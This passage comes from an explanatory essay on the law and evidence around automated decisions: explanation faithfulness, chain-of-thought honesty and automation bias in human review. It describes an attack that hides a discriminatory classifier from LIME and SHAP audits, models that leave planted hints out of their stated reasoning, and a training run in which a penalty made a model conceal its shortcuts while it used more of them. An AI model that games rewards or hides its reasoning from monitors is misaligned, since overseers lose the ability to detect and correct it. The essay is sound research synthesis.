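The UK has already moved away from the European approach. Since 5 February 2026, its law has allowed most solely automated decisions as long as deployers give people information about the decision, let them make representations, and enable them to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO, quoted on the Inside Privacy blog, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

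A UK lender may now use its formula to refuse the applicant without anyone looking at her case, provided it offers a review afterwards. This is close to what Cohen and colleagues recommend. To use the review, the applicant would have to learn that somebody else's debts had counted against her, and whether she does depends on what the lender must tell her.

The ICO's guidance on the new rules is not yet final. *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes the guidance as a draft for consultation that will inform a statutory code of practice. *AdTech 3.0* (2026), which the ICO published on 13 November, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

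In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's own rule in a package called the Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the amendment that delayed the AI Act's duties. Article 22 would list the conditions under which companies may automate significant decisions, instead of granting a right. Most importantly, a company could rely on the exception for contracts even if a person could have made the decision. Regulators have held that full automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work, such as having an employee decide.

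PPC Land argues that the Uber case would have been different under this text. Uber could have claimed that automatic suspensions were necessary for its contracts with drivers, without having to show why its staff could not review them first. It would still have had to prove that the suspensions were necessary. The finding that Uber failed to inform drivers rests on a different article.

The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the rewrite. PPC Land described the law as still changing in August 2026. In mid-October, *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) still presented Article 22 as the provision that restricts decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

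## Whether explanations report what the classifier did

A reviewer who can overrule a classifier and an applicant who wants to object to its output both need to know what that output depended on. Often they have only a post-hoc explanation. If the explanation is wrong about what the classifier did, they may look for the error in the wrong place.

An explanation can be faithful even when the decision is wrong. "We refused you because of three missed payments" is faithful to the invented lender's formula, even though somebody else missed those payments. An explanation can also sound sensible and be unfaithful, and the only way to find out is to compare it with the model. Researchers made this comparison in several ways between 2018 and 2022, and some of the most popular explanation methods did badly.

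### Image explanations that ignored the model

A saliency map is a feature attribution for pictures that highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to the classification. If it highlights the bird in a photograph, people tend to conclude that the network recognised the bird. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compared the maps before and after. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a faithful map should change a great deal.

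The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. GradCAM maps did respond to the randomisation, as did maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Maps from Integrated Gradients, another popular method, still showed the outline of the bird after several rounds of randomisation, but they no longer matched the original map on which pixels counted for the classification and which counted against it.

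In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training pictures. The networks memorised the wrong labels but did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that its maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. They point out that an explanation that stays the same after someone randomly reassigns the diagnoses in a set of CT scans does not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

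Later research is more encouraging. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every tested method that leaves gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP for neural networks, responds to randomised weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the task. Its researchers made pictures containing both a digit and a shape, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the shape. Even Guided Backpropagation passed a modified test of this kind. Some newer image classifiers also do well on the original test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents one whose maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights.

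However, a method can pass these tests without being faithful. A program that turned the weights into a meaningless pattern would pass, because the pattern would change with the weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges that researchers usually have no correct map to compare a method's output with.

### A classifier built to pass inspection

Adebayo and colleagues studied explanations that were unfaithful by accident, but a deployer could also make them unfaithful on purpose. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) imagine a company that wants to use a discriminatory classifier and has to let a regulator examine it with these two methods. Both methods alter a person's data and observe how the output changes, and the altered data often look artificial. For example, LIME might add random noise to a loan applicant's record and produce a record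 with 2.3 missed payments.

The company can therefore train a second classifier to distinguish real cases from artificial ones, and combine it with two others:

e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real case, and ψ(x) otherwise

The discriminatory classifier f makes the decisions about real people, but the explanation method mostly measures the behaviour of a harmless classifier, ψ.

The researchers tried this on three datasets. They made f as discriminatory as possible by having it use only race or gender. In the simplest version of the attack, ψ relied on a single harmless input. The table shows how often the attack stopped the explanation from ranking race or gender as the most important input.

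| Dataset | Sole basis of the real decisions | Hidden from LIME | Hidden from SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | Race | 100% | 84% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 communities) | Race | 100% | 100% |
| German Credit (1,000 loan applicants) | Gender | 91% | 85% |

SHAP was harder to fool. When ψ used two harmless inputs, the attack succeeded in only 67% of cases on COMPAS and 71% on the crime data. Slack and colleagues attribute this to SHAP's rule that the shares must add up to the whole score, which tends to spread the credit over several inputs. The combined classifier designed to fool SHAP also mistook some real cases for artificial ones, so it matched the discriminatory classifier's decisions in only 75% to 91% of real cases, compared with 100% for the version designed to fool LIME.

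The attack depends on a detector that tells real cases from artificial ones. When the detector was poor, LIME and SHAP both correctly identified race as the most important input. A classifier designed to fool LIME failed to fool SHAP, so a regulator benefits from keeping its choice of method secret. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to defend both methods against the attack.

A simpler defence is to look at the classifier's decisions on real people. The German Credit classifier still sorted real applicants entirely by gender, so anyone who compared its decisions for men and women would have seen this immediately. This supports testing classifiers, at least when a hidden pattern might affect a whole group. An applicant who receives only her own explanation can't make this comparison.

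### Different methods, different answers

Two methods can explain the same output differently, even if nobody cheats. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often run into disagreements between methods. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

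The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. On COMPAS data, which has only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on German Credit, which has 20 inputs, and stronger still on news articles, where each word is an input. For most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the 11 most important words appeared at the same rank in both explanations. LIME and SHAP agreed closely on photographs when the researchers divided each picture into large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score individual pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

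Explanations can disagree and still all be true. The lender's formula is simple enough to compute two of them exactly, using the average applicant from the earlier SHAP example as the comparison.

| Input | Effect on z of one more unit | Share of the gap to an average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Income (thousand euros) | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Missed payments | −0.3 | −0.75 |
| Years in job | +0.1 | −0.10 |

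Missed payments ranks first in both columns, but the other two inputs are in opposite orders. Only missed payments has the same sign in both. Rank agreement and sign agreement, as Krishna and colleagues measure them, are each one third, although both columns are correct. The gradient in the first column shows what would happen if an input changed, while the SHAP values in the second show how the applicant differs from the average. An applicant who reads the −0.25 as advice might conclude that earning more would count against her.

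It is therefore important for users to know which question a method answers, and many apparently do not. Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to people who work with such explanations, and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training models so that explanation methods agree about them more often. Users would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but methods that agree can still be wrong about what the model did.

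A newer result suggests that some of the instability can't be removed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete. The proof is short, and the researchers checked it by computer. Suppose income and monthly rent rise and fall together, and two good models are trained on the same data, but one relies mainly on income and the other mainly on rent. A faithful ranking must put income first for one model and rent first for the other, while a stable ranking must be the same for both. A complete ranking has to put either income or rent first, so it can't be both faithful and stable.

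This is another case of model multiplicity. A lender that retrains its model every year could give the same applicant a different main reason each time, and each reason could be faithful to the model that produced it. The lender could avoid this by treating income and rent as tied, but the explanation would be less specific.

### A theorem about feature attribution

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some of the most popular methods can do no better than guessing on questions such as "Would a higher income have raised my score?" and "Does the score depend on this input at all?" This is the most general negative result, and it applies to any method with two properties.

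SHAP and Integrated Gradients both have two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness makes the shares SHAP assigns to the inputs add up to the gap between a person's score and the average. Linearity requires that if a model adds up a separate curve for each input, an input's share depends only on its own curve.

An invented example shows how completeness causes trouble. Two models estimate an applicant's chance of repayment from income alone. Applicants are split equally among the four incomes below, and the entries are the models' estimates.

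| Income (thousand euros) | 30 | 50 | 55 | 90 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

For someone who earns 50,000 euros, both models give a score of 0.5, which is 0.1 below the average. Income is the only input, so its share is −0.1 in both. But a raise to 55,000 euros would improve her score under Model A and reduce it under Model B, so nobody could tell from the −0.1 whether the raise would help her.

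Bilodeau and colleagues show that such pairs exist for any behaviour a user might want to distinguish. Whatever rule the user adopts for interpreting the attribution,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user may want to detect models in which more income lowers the score. Sensitivity is then the probability that the user's rule detects such a model, and specificity is the probability that it clears a model in which more income does not lower the score. Each probability is for the model on which the rule does worst. A coin toss gives 0.5 for each, which reaches the theorem's limit.

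The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around the person's value, and the data used for comparison include some cases outside the range the user is asking about.
- The type of model is flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the person with a different pattern, made of straight pieces, further away.

Neural networks of moderate size meet the second assumption. The lender's formula does not, because its slope is the same everywhere. Attribution methods describe such formulas correctly. Credit models based on decision trees do not strictly meet the assumption, because their scores change in steps, but they can have the same problem, since a decision tree could produce every number in the table.

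The worst-case result might matter little if bad cases were rare, so the researchers tested how common they were. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets (five of tables and three of images), changed one input at a time, and checked whether the attribution would have predicted the network's response. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all experiments. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did well on images. The networks were small, and the results might differ for other kinds of model, but these are not artificial cases like Models A and B.

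Despite the theorem, an attribution can still accurately describe how a score differs from the average, which is all that completeness guarantees. Gradients correctly describe the effects of very small changes. A user can also answer the original question directly by running the model many times.

### When the classifier writes its own reasons

A platform can give a language model a user's post and the platform's rules, and ask whether the post breaks them. An employer can give it a CV and a job advert, and ask whether the applicant fits the job. The model returns a decision and a reason in ordinary sentences, so LIME and SHAP seem unnecessary.

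The reason a language model gives for a classification may not be what caused it. The model writes its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on all the text before it. If it writes "remove this post" and then gives a reason, that written reason can't have caused the decision, because the decision came first. Reasoning models write out their reasoning before the decision, in what researchers call a chain of thought, so the reasoning can influence the decision, but so can anything in the prompt. For example, an applicant's name might lower the rating of her CV through the network's internal calculations without appearing in the reasoning.

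To test whether a model's written reasoning reports what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint very probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In the best-known test, by Chen and colleagues in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

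In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and had little relation to model size.

These percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is judged. For the figures above, another language model was used to classify whether the reasoning really relied on the hint. Young also used a second procedure, which searched for keywords first and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three models.

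| Planted hint | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

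By the stricter judge, the models least often acknowledged hints that gave an earlier answer or an expert's opinion. These hints most resemble what a moderation system might find in its files, such as a previous warning or a note from a senior colleague. However, the study used exam questions, and a model that weighs a post against written rules may behave differently. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of Young's hints, almost twice the rate that Chen and colleagues found, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit.

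The person affected may see even less than the researchers did. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. The prompt asked only for an answer, so this gap does not prove that the models were hiding anything. But a platform that deletes the reasoning and keeps the final answer may be deleting the more faithful of the two.

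*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted a passage into a model's reasoning, instructing it to leave an obvious item, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some passages gave a mild justification, such as that pseudo-scientific groups had misused Einstein's name, and others gave an extreme one, such as hatred of humans. As the title indicates, the inserted reasoning affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this. Written reasoning can therefore help cause a decision and still be missing from the model's later account of it.

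### Penalising what a model writes

Developers may be tempted to train a model not to write reasoning that reveals something bad. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the model could earn a high score by taking shortcuts instead of doing the task properly. A penalty for shortcuts also affected the model's written reasoning.

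According to a passage from the report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the number unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to 459. The number that a reader could find in the reasoning would have fallen only from 888 to 801.

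In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model's silence about them in the other run, although it comes from a single small experiment.

A deployer could easily make the same mistake with a classifier. Suppose an employer finds that its screening model sometimes writes "she may take parental leave" and retrains it to avoid such remarks. The remarks would disappear, but the model might keep marking women down. The employer would have lost its best evidence of discrimination and would have to compare the ratings of men and women to detect it.

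### Reading a model's activations

Reviewers who doubt what a model writes could look at its internal calculations. When a neural network processes a post or a CV, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A single number usually means little, but a pattern across many may correspond to a concept people can name.

A probe is a small classifier that tests for one such pattern. To find out whether a CV-screening model encodes an applicant's sex, a developer could run the model on several thousand CVs from applicants whose sex is known, record the activations h from one layer, and fit a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the lender's. The fitted regression estimates the probability that an applicant is a woman, using a list of weights w, one for each activation. If the probe works on new CVs without names, the activations contain information about sex, even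 if the model never writes about it.

Activations can contain information that doesn't affect the decision, so the developer would also have to change them along the direction w and see whether the rating changes. TCAV, an early method that Slack and colleagues cite as a tool for finding discriminatory bias, does something similar for image classifiers. It finds the direction that corresponds to a concept, such as stripes, and measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for a category, such as zebra. The result describes the classifier's general behaviour rather than one decision.

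With a probe, someone has to think of the concept first. Sparse features are an attempt to avoid this. A second network learns to rebuild each list of activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. It minimises

‖h − Σ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

where dᵢ are the directions, aᵢ is how strongly each one is active, and λ is the price of using more of them. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly and give it a name. For a removed post, a reviewer might see that directions named "threat" and "sports commentary" were both active, and suspect that the model had misread a remark about a football match. But the names are people's interpretations, and the rebuilt activations never match the originals perfectly. A list of active features is therefore another post-hoc explanation, and people need to test it like any other.

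The evidence that internal methods can improve a review is promising but indirect. GradCAM, which passed the sanity checks of Adebayo and colleagues, uses the activations of a network's last image-processing layer, so its maps depend on the trained model. For language models, Young describes research that used probes to look for information missing from the written reasoning about whether an answer is correct. This research does not come close to explaining why a platform removed a particular post. A convincing test would start with decisions whose cause is known, for example because researchers planted a hint, and measure how often a reviewer with access to the activations identifies the cause.

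Internal methods also need access to the network itself. A bank or platform that rents its model from a supplier may see only the inputs and outputs.

### Checking an explanation by changing the inputs

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can accept most of this evidence, but they reply that an explanation doesn't have to describe the whole model as long as someone can check the part it does describe. Counterfactuals are the easiest kind to check. If the lender tells the applicant that a clean record would have got her the loan, anyone with the formula can set her missed payments to zero and get a z of 1.0, above the threshold of 0.847. If the lender had instead told her that two more years in her job would be enough, the same check would give 0.3, showing that the explanation was wrong.

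Bilodeau and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their own theorem. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered cases to find out. Suppose the question is whether the score moves by at least ε when one input changes by up to δ. If the score can change at most L times as fast as the input, n random trials never raise a false alarm and detect a real effect with probability

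1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

With ε at 0.01, δ at 0.05 and L at 1, five trials detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of trials needed grows very quickly when several inputs change together. For ten inputs, the researchers calculate that detecting the effect more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 trials.

The same approach works for language models. In the hint experiments, researchers used it by running each question with and without the hint. A platform could rerun a moderation decision without the user's name or earlier warnings, several times if the output varies between runs. The model's written reasoning, even if incomplete, can suggest what to change first. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can remain very informative for people monitoring a model even if it is not fully faithful.

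Changing one input at a time can miss an input's influence. If the loan applicant earned 30,000 euros instead of 50,000, removing her three missed payments would raise her z from −0.9 to 0, and the lender would still refuse her. Someone who checked only the decision would see no sign that the missed payments mattered. They would find the influence by also checking the score or by changing two inputs together.

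The altered cases also need to be realistic. Otherwise a dishonest deployer could detect them, as in the attack by Slack and colleagues, and an honest deployer's model might behave oddly on them because its training data contained nothing similar. Whoever runs the check must use the same version of the model that made the decision. The applicant, or someone acting for her, can run the check only if the lender keeps that version and lets them submit altered applications to it.

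## Whether human reviewers catch a classifier's errors

Even a faithful explanation has no effect until somebody acts on it. A loan officer who reads that three missed payments led to a refusal might phone the applicant to ask about them, or might just confirm the refusal. Review can also introduce errors, because an officer who doubts the classifier will sometimes reject a correct output. Whether review makes decisions more accurate depends on how often the classifier is wrong, how often reviewers catch its errors, and how often they reject correct outputs.

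### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a classifier sorts cases into two categories and gets a share e of them wrong. A reviewer overturns a share h of the wrong outputs and a share f of the right ones. Review then corrects h × e of all cases and spoils f × (1 − e) of them, so it raises accuracy only if

h / f > (1 − e) / e

With an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so the reviewer has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one. The table shows two reviewers who each check the same 10,000 cases.

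| | No review | Reviewer A (h = 40%, f = 5%) | Reviewer B (h = 60%, f = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h / f | – | 8 | 30 |
| Wrong outputs corrected | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Right outputs overturned | 0 | 475 | 190 |
| Errors at the end | 500 | 775 | 390 |

Reviewer A is eight times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, but because there are 19 right outputs for every wrong one, A still overturns more right outputs than wrong ones. A also overturns more outputs overall than Reviewer B, 6.75% against 4.9%, so a high override rate doesn't show that review is working.

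Human review becomes harder to justify as classifiers become more accurate. If a classifier is wrong in 1% of cases, review reduces errors only when the share of errors that reviewers correct is more than 99 times the share of correct classifications they wrongly change. In 10,000 cases, a reviewer who corrects 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct classifications would correct 60 of the 100 errors and add 198 new ones. When a deployer buys a more accurate classifier, reviewers who used to reduce errors may therefore start to increase them, even though they work exactly as before.

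Deployers can make the task easier by choosing which cases people review. Suppose the 1,000 cases closest to the threshold contain 200 of the 500 errors. The error rate among those cases is 20% and the required ratio is only 4, so even Reviewer A helps, correcting 80 errors and adding 40. This would not help the loan applicant, whose score of 0.525 is far from the threshold of 0.7.

The formula also treats all errors as equally bad. If a lender considers a wrong refusal twice as serious as a bad loan, someone who reviews only refusals needs half the ratio. The value of h depends on what reviewers can see as well as on their skill. If a quarter of all errors come from false credit records and officers see only the records, they cannot identify those errors.

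### Reviewers who see a wrong suggestion

Researchers can measure h and f by deliberately giving people wrong suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

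The first two columns below show how often the radiologists gave the right grade. The other two measure their performance as reviewers. Here h is the share of wrong suggestions they replaced with the right grade, and f is the share of right suggestions they did not follow.

| Radiologists | Right grade when suggestion was right | Right grade when suggestion was wrong | h / f | Accuracy with 30% wrong suggestions |
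|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 1.0 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 1.3 | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 2.6 | 71% |

With 30% of the suggestions wrong, the break-even ratio is 2.3. Only the very experienced radiologists exceeded it, and their accuracy was barely above the 70% they would have scored by accepting every suggestion. If only 5% of the suggestions had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, all three groups would have been less accurate than the suggestions alone.

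These figures may not carry over to hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the AI system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they believe is an algorithm's advice. Very experienced readers did better in a smaller experiment with brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

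A classifier can also make people overlook things. The trade publication AuntMinnie describes another mammography experiment in *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. When the AI missed a cancer, the share of cancers that radiologists detected fell from a median of 71% to 39%. They were less likely to look at the cancer and spent less time on it when they did. The AI seems to have influenced their search as well as their judgment of what they found.

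In all these experiments, each wrong suggestion was an isolated mistake, but a biased classifier repeats the same mistake, which could make it easier to notice. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased model. Half of them also saw heatmaps marking the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model.

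| | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who noticed that the model was relying on the bones instead of the lungs had good reason to ignore it. The heatmaps recovered about two points of the lost accuracy, which could easily be chance. The margin of error allows for a benefit of seven points, but even that would leave clinicians less accurate than with no AI.

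*Disparate Interactions* (2019), by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, found similar problems with risk scores in criminal justice. People recruited online predicted how likely defendants were to miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. They could not judge the accuracy of the score or of their own predictions. They also introduced racial bias in how they used the score, as they were more inclined to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants.

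### What explanations add on average

Jabbour and colleagues' result fits the wider evidence. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments in which people made yes-or-no decisions. People given AI advice with an explanation outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations. They outperformed people given the advice alone by only 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the advice. If the standard deviation of reviewers' accuracy is ten percentage points, the explanation adds less than one percentage point.

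The true benefit may be even smaller than 0.09, because that figure averages all the experiments, including those Haag rated as more open to bias. One reason for such a rating was that the researchers did not say how they had assigned people to groups.

| Risk of bias in the experiment | Extra benefit of the explanation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not statistically significant) |
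| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations that show similar cases, so reviewers would probably not do much better if deployers switched from one standard method to another. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons that illustrates the usual pattern. The surgeons' accuracy on brain scans was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI, and 88.5% with AI and a saliency map.

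Average accuracy can stay the same even when people become worse at catching errors. If an explanation made people accept more outputs of every kind, they would accept more right ones and more wrong ones, and the two effects could cancel out. Studies that report h and f separately are more informative for anyone designing a review.

Researchers have also tried explaining a classifier's bias instead of its individual outputs. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 laypeople to grant or deny parole to candidates whose criminal histories came from the COMPAS data. The participants decided some cases alone, some with AI advice, and some with advice and a chart showing how biased the AI was against Black or white candidates. The advice and the charts were simulated, and the advice was right exactly half the time.

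Participants followed the advice in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, which is not a significant difference. Their accuracy was about 60% with or without it. The researchers still report that the chart made decisions fairer, because each participant's accuracy differed less between male and female candidates and between Black and white candidates.

A simpler explanation for the smaller gaps is that participants made more decisions when they had help. They made 8 decisions alone, 16 with advice, and 32 with advice and a chart. Because the researchers ignored the direction of each gap, even an unbiased person would show one by chance, and it would shrink as she made more decisions.

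| | Alone | With advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average gap between men and women (points) | 24 | 17 | 11 |
| Average gap between Black and white candidates (points) | 27 | 17 | 11 |
| Gap expected by chance at 60% accuracy (points) | 27 | 19 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the unequal numbers would not matter. But chance alone would be expected to produce gaps at least as large as almost all of those they observed, so the experiment is weak evidence that the chart reduced anyone's bias.

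### When people improve on the classifier

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, compared people and AI working together with whichever of them did better alone. Across 106 experiments, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations on average, though it outperformed people working alone by 0.64. This result could encourage a hospital that wants to help its doctors, but it is a bad sign for anyone who relies on doctors to correct the AI.

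The average conceals a large difference. Where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
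| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. People who are bad at spotting fake reviews can't tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

Human review is a problematic safeguard because deployers usually adopt a classifier when it predicts better than their staff, or at least as well at lower cost, and in those cases review tends to reduce accuracy. However, loan officers can help without predicting repayment better than the formula if they do something it can't, such as finding out whose debts are in the file. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. The average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to be sure.

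Most of these experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reviewed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that only ten included conditions where participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

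When people received explanations but no feedback, people and the system together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people received both, the combination did 0.30 better, although the margin of error includes zero. Berger and colleagues argue that people need feedback to learn when an explanation signals a mistake. However, the comparison is between different experiments, none of which varied the feedback itself, so some other difference between them could explain the result.

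If Berger and colleagues are right, many real reviewers work under the worst conditions, because they get little feedback on their decisions. A loan officer who confirms a refusal never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid, and a manager who rejects a job candidate never sees how she would have done the job. Deployers could create some feedback by fully investigating a random sample of decisions and telling reviewers which ones they got wrong. These investigations would identify errors in records more easily than errors in prediction.

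### What helps reviewers

One promising change is to have reviewers form a view before they see the classifier's output. In a second paper, Green and Chen compared several ways of presenting risk scores and found that people predicted better when they made their own prediction first and then revised it. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) summarises this and two related experiments. In one, by Fogliato and colleagues, people who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI. In the other, by Buçinca and colleagues, methods that forced people to think, including deciding first, reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people liked them less. These results agree with the apartment-price experiments, where showing people a formula no longer did harm if they wrote down their own estimate first.

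Spillner and colleagues' own experiment shows why this may not be enough. They asked 283 people to predict which university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion, and then made a final choice. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, just below the 73% the AI achieved alone. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the AI's explanation.

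The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the wrong answer. Only 13% followed it. In all of these cases, the AI agreed with the participant's first choice. In general, participants spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them. Saving time this way is reasonable, but it means people look less closely when they and the classifier make the same mistake.

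That would probably happen to the loan applicant, because the officer and the formula rely on the same false record. Having reviewers decide first protects people against a classifier's faulty reasoning, but not against faulty data.

Explanations seem to help more when they make an answer easier to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to choose the right exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI. In an easy maze, people could check the AI's answer about as quickly without an explanation, and explanations made little difference. In a hard maze, highlighting the AI's route let people see quickly whether it ran through a wall, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. A written explanation that took as long to check as the maze took to solve did not have this benefit.

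Reviewers can rarely trace a loan decision step by step, but a list of missed payments with companies and dates would be similarly quick to check. They could not as quickly check a figure for how much those payments lowered the score. The heatmaps in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment fell between these two kinds of explanation. They showed that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, but the clinicians still had to work out what that meant and make the diagnosis themselves.

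### Experts at their own work

Many experiments use people who know nothing about the task and have no stake in the result. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, think this explains much of the disagreement about automation bias. By their count, nine studies found it and four did not. Those four all recruited experts and gave them tasks like the ones they do at work. Three studies with experts doing realistic tasks did find automation bias, but their evidence was much weaker than the rest. About half of the studies that found it used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had to judge things like whether a criminal would reoffend.

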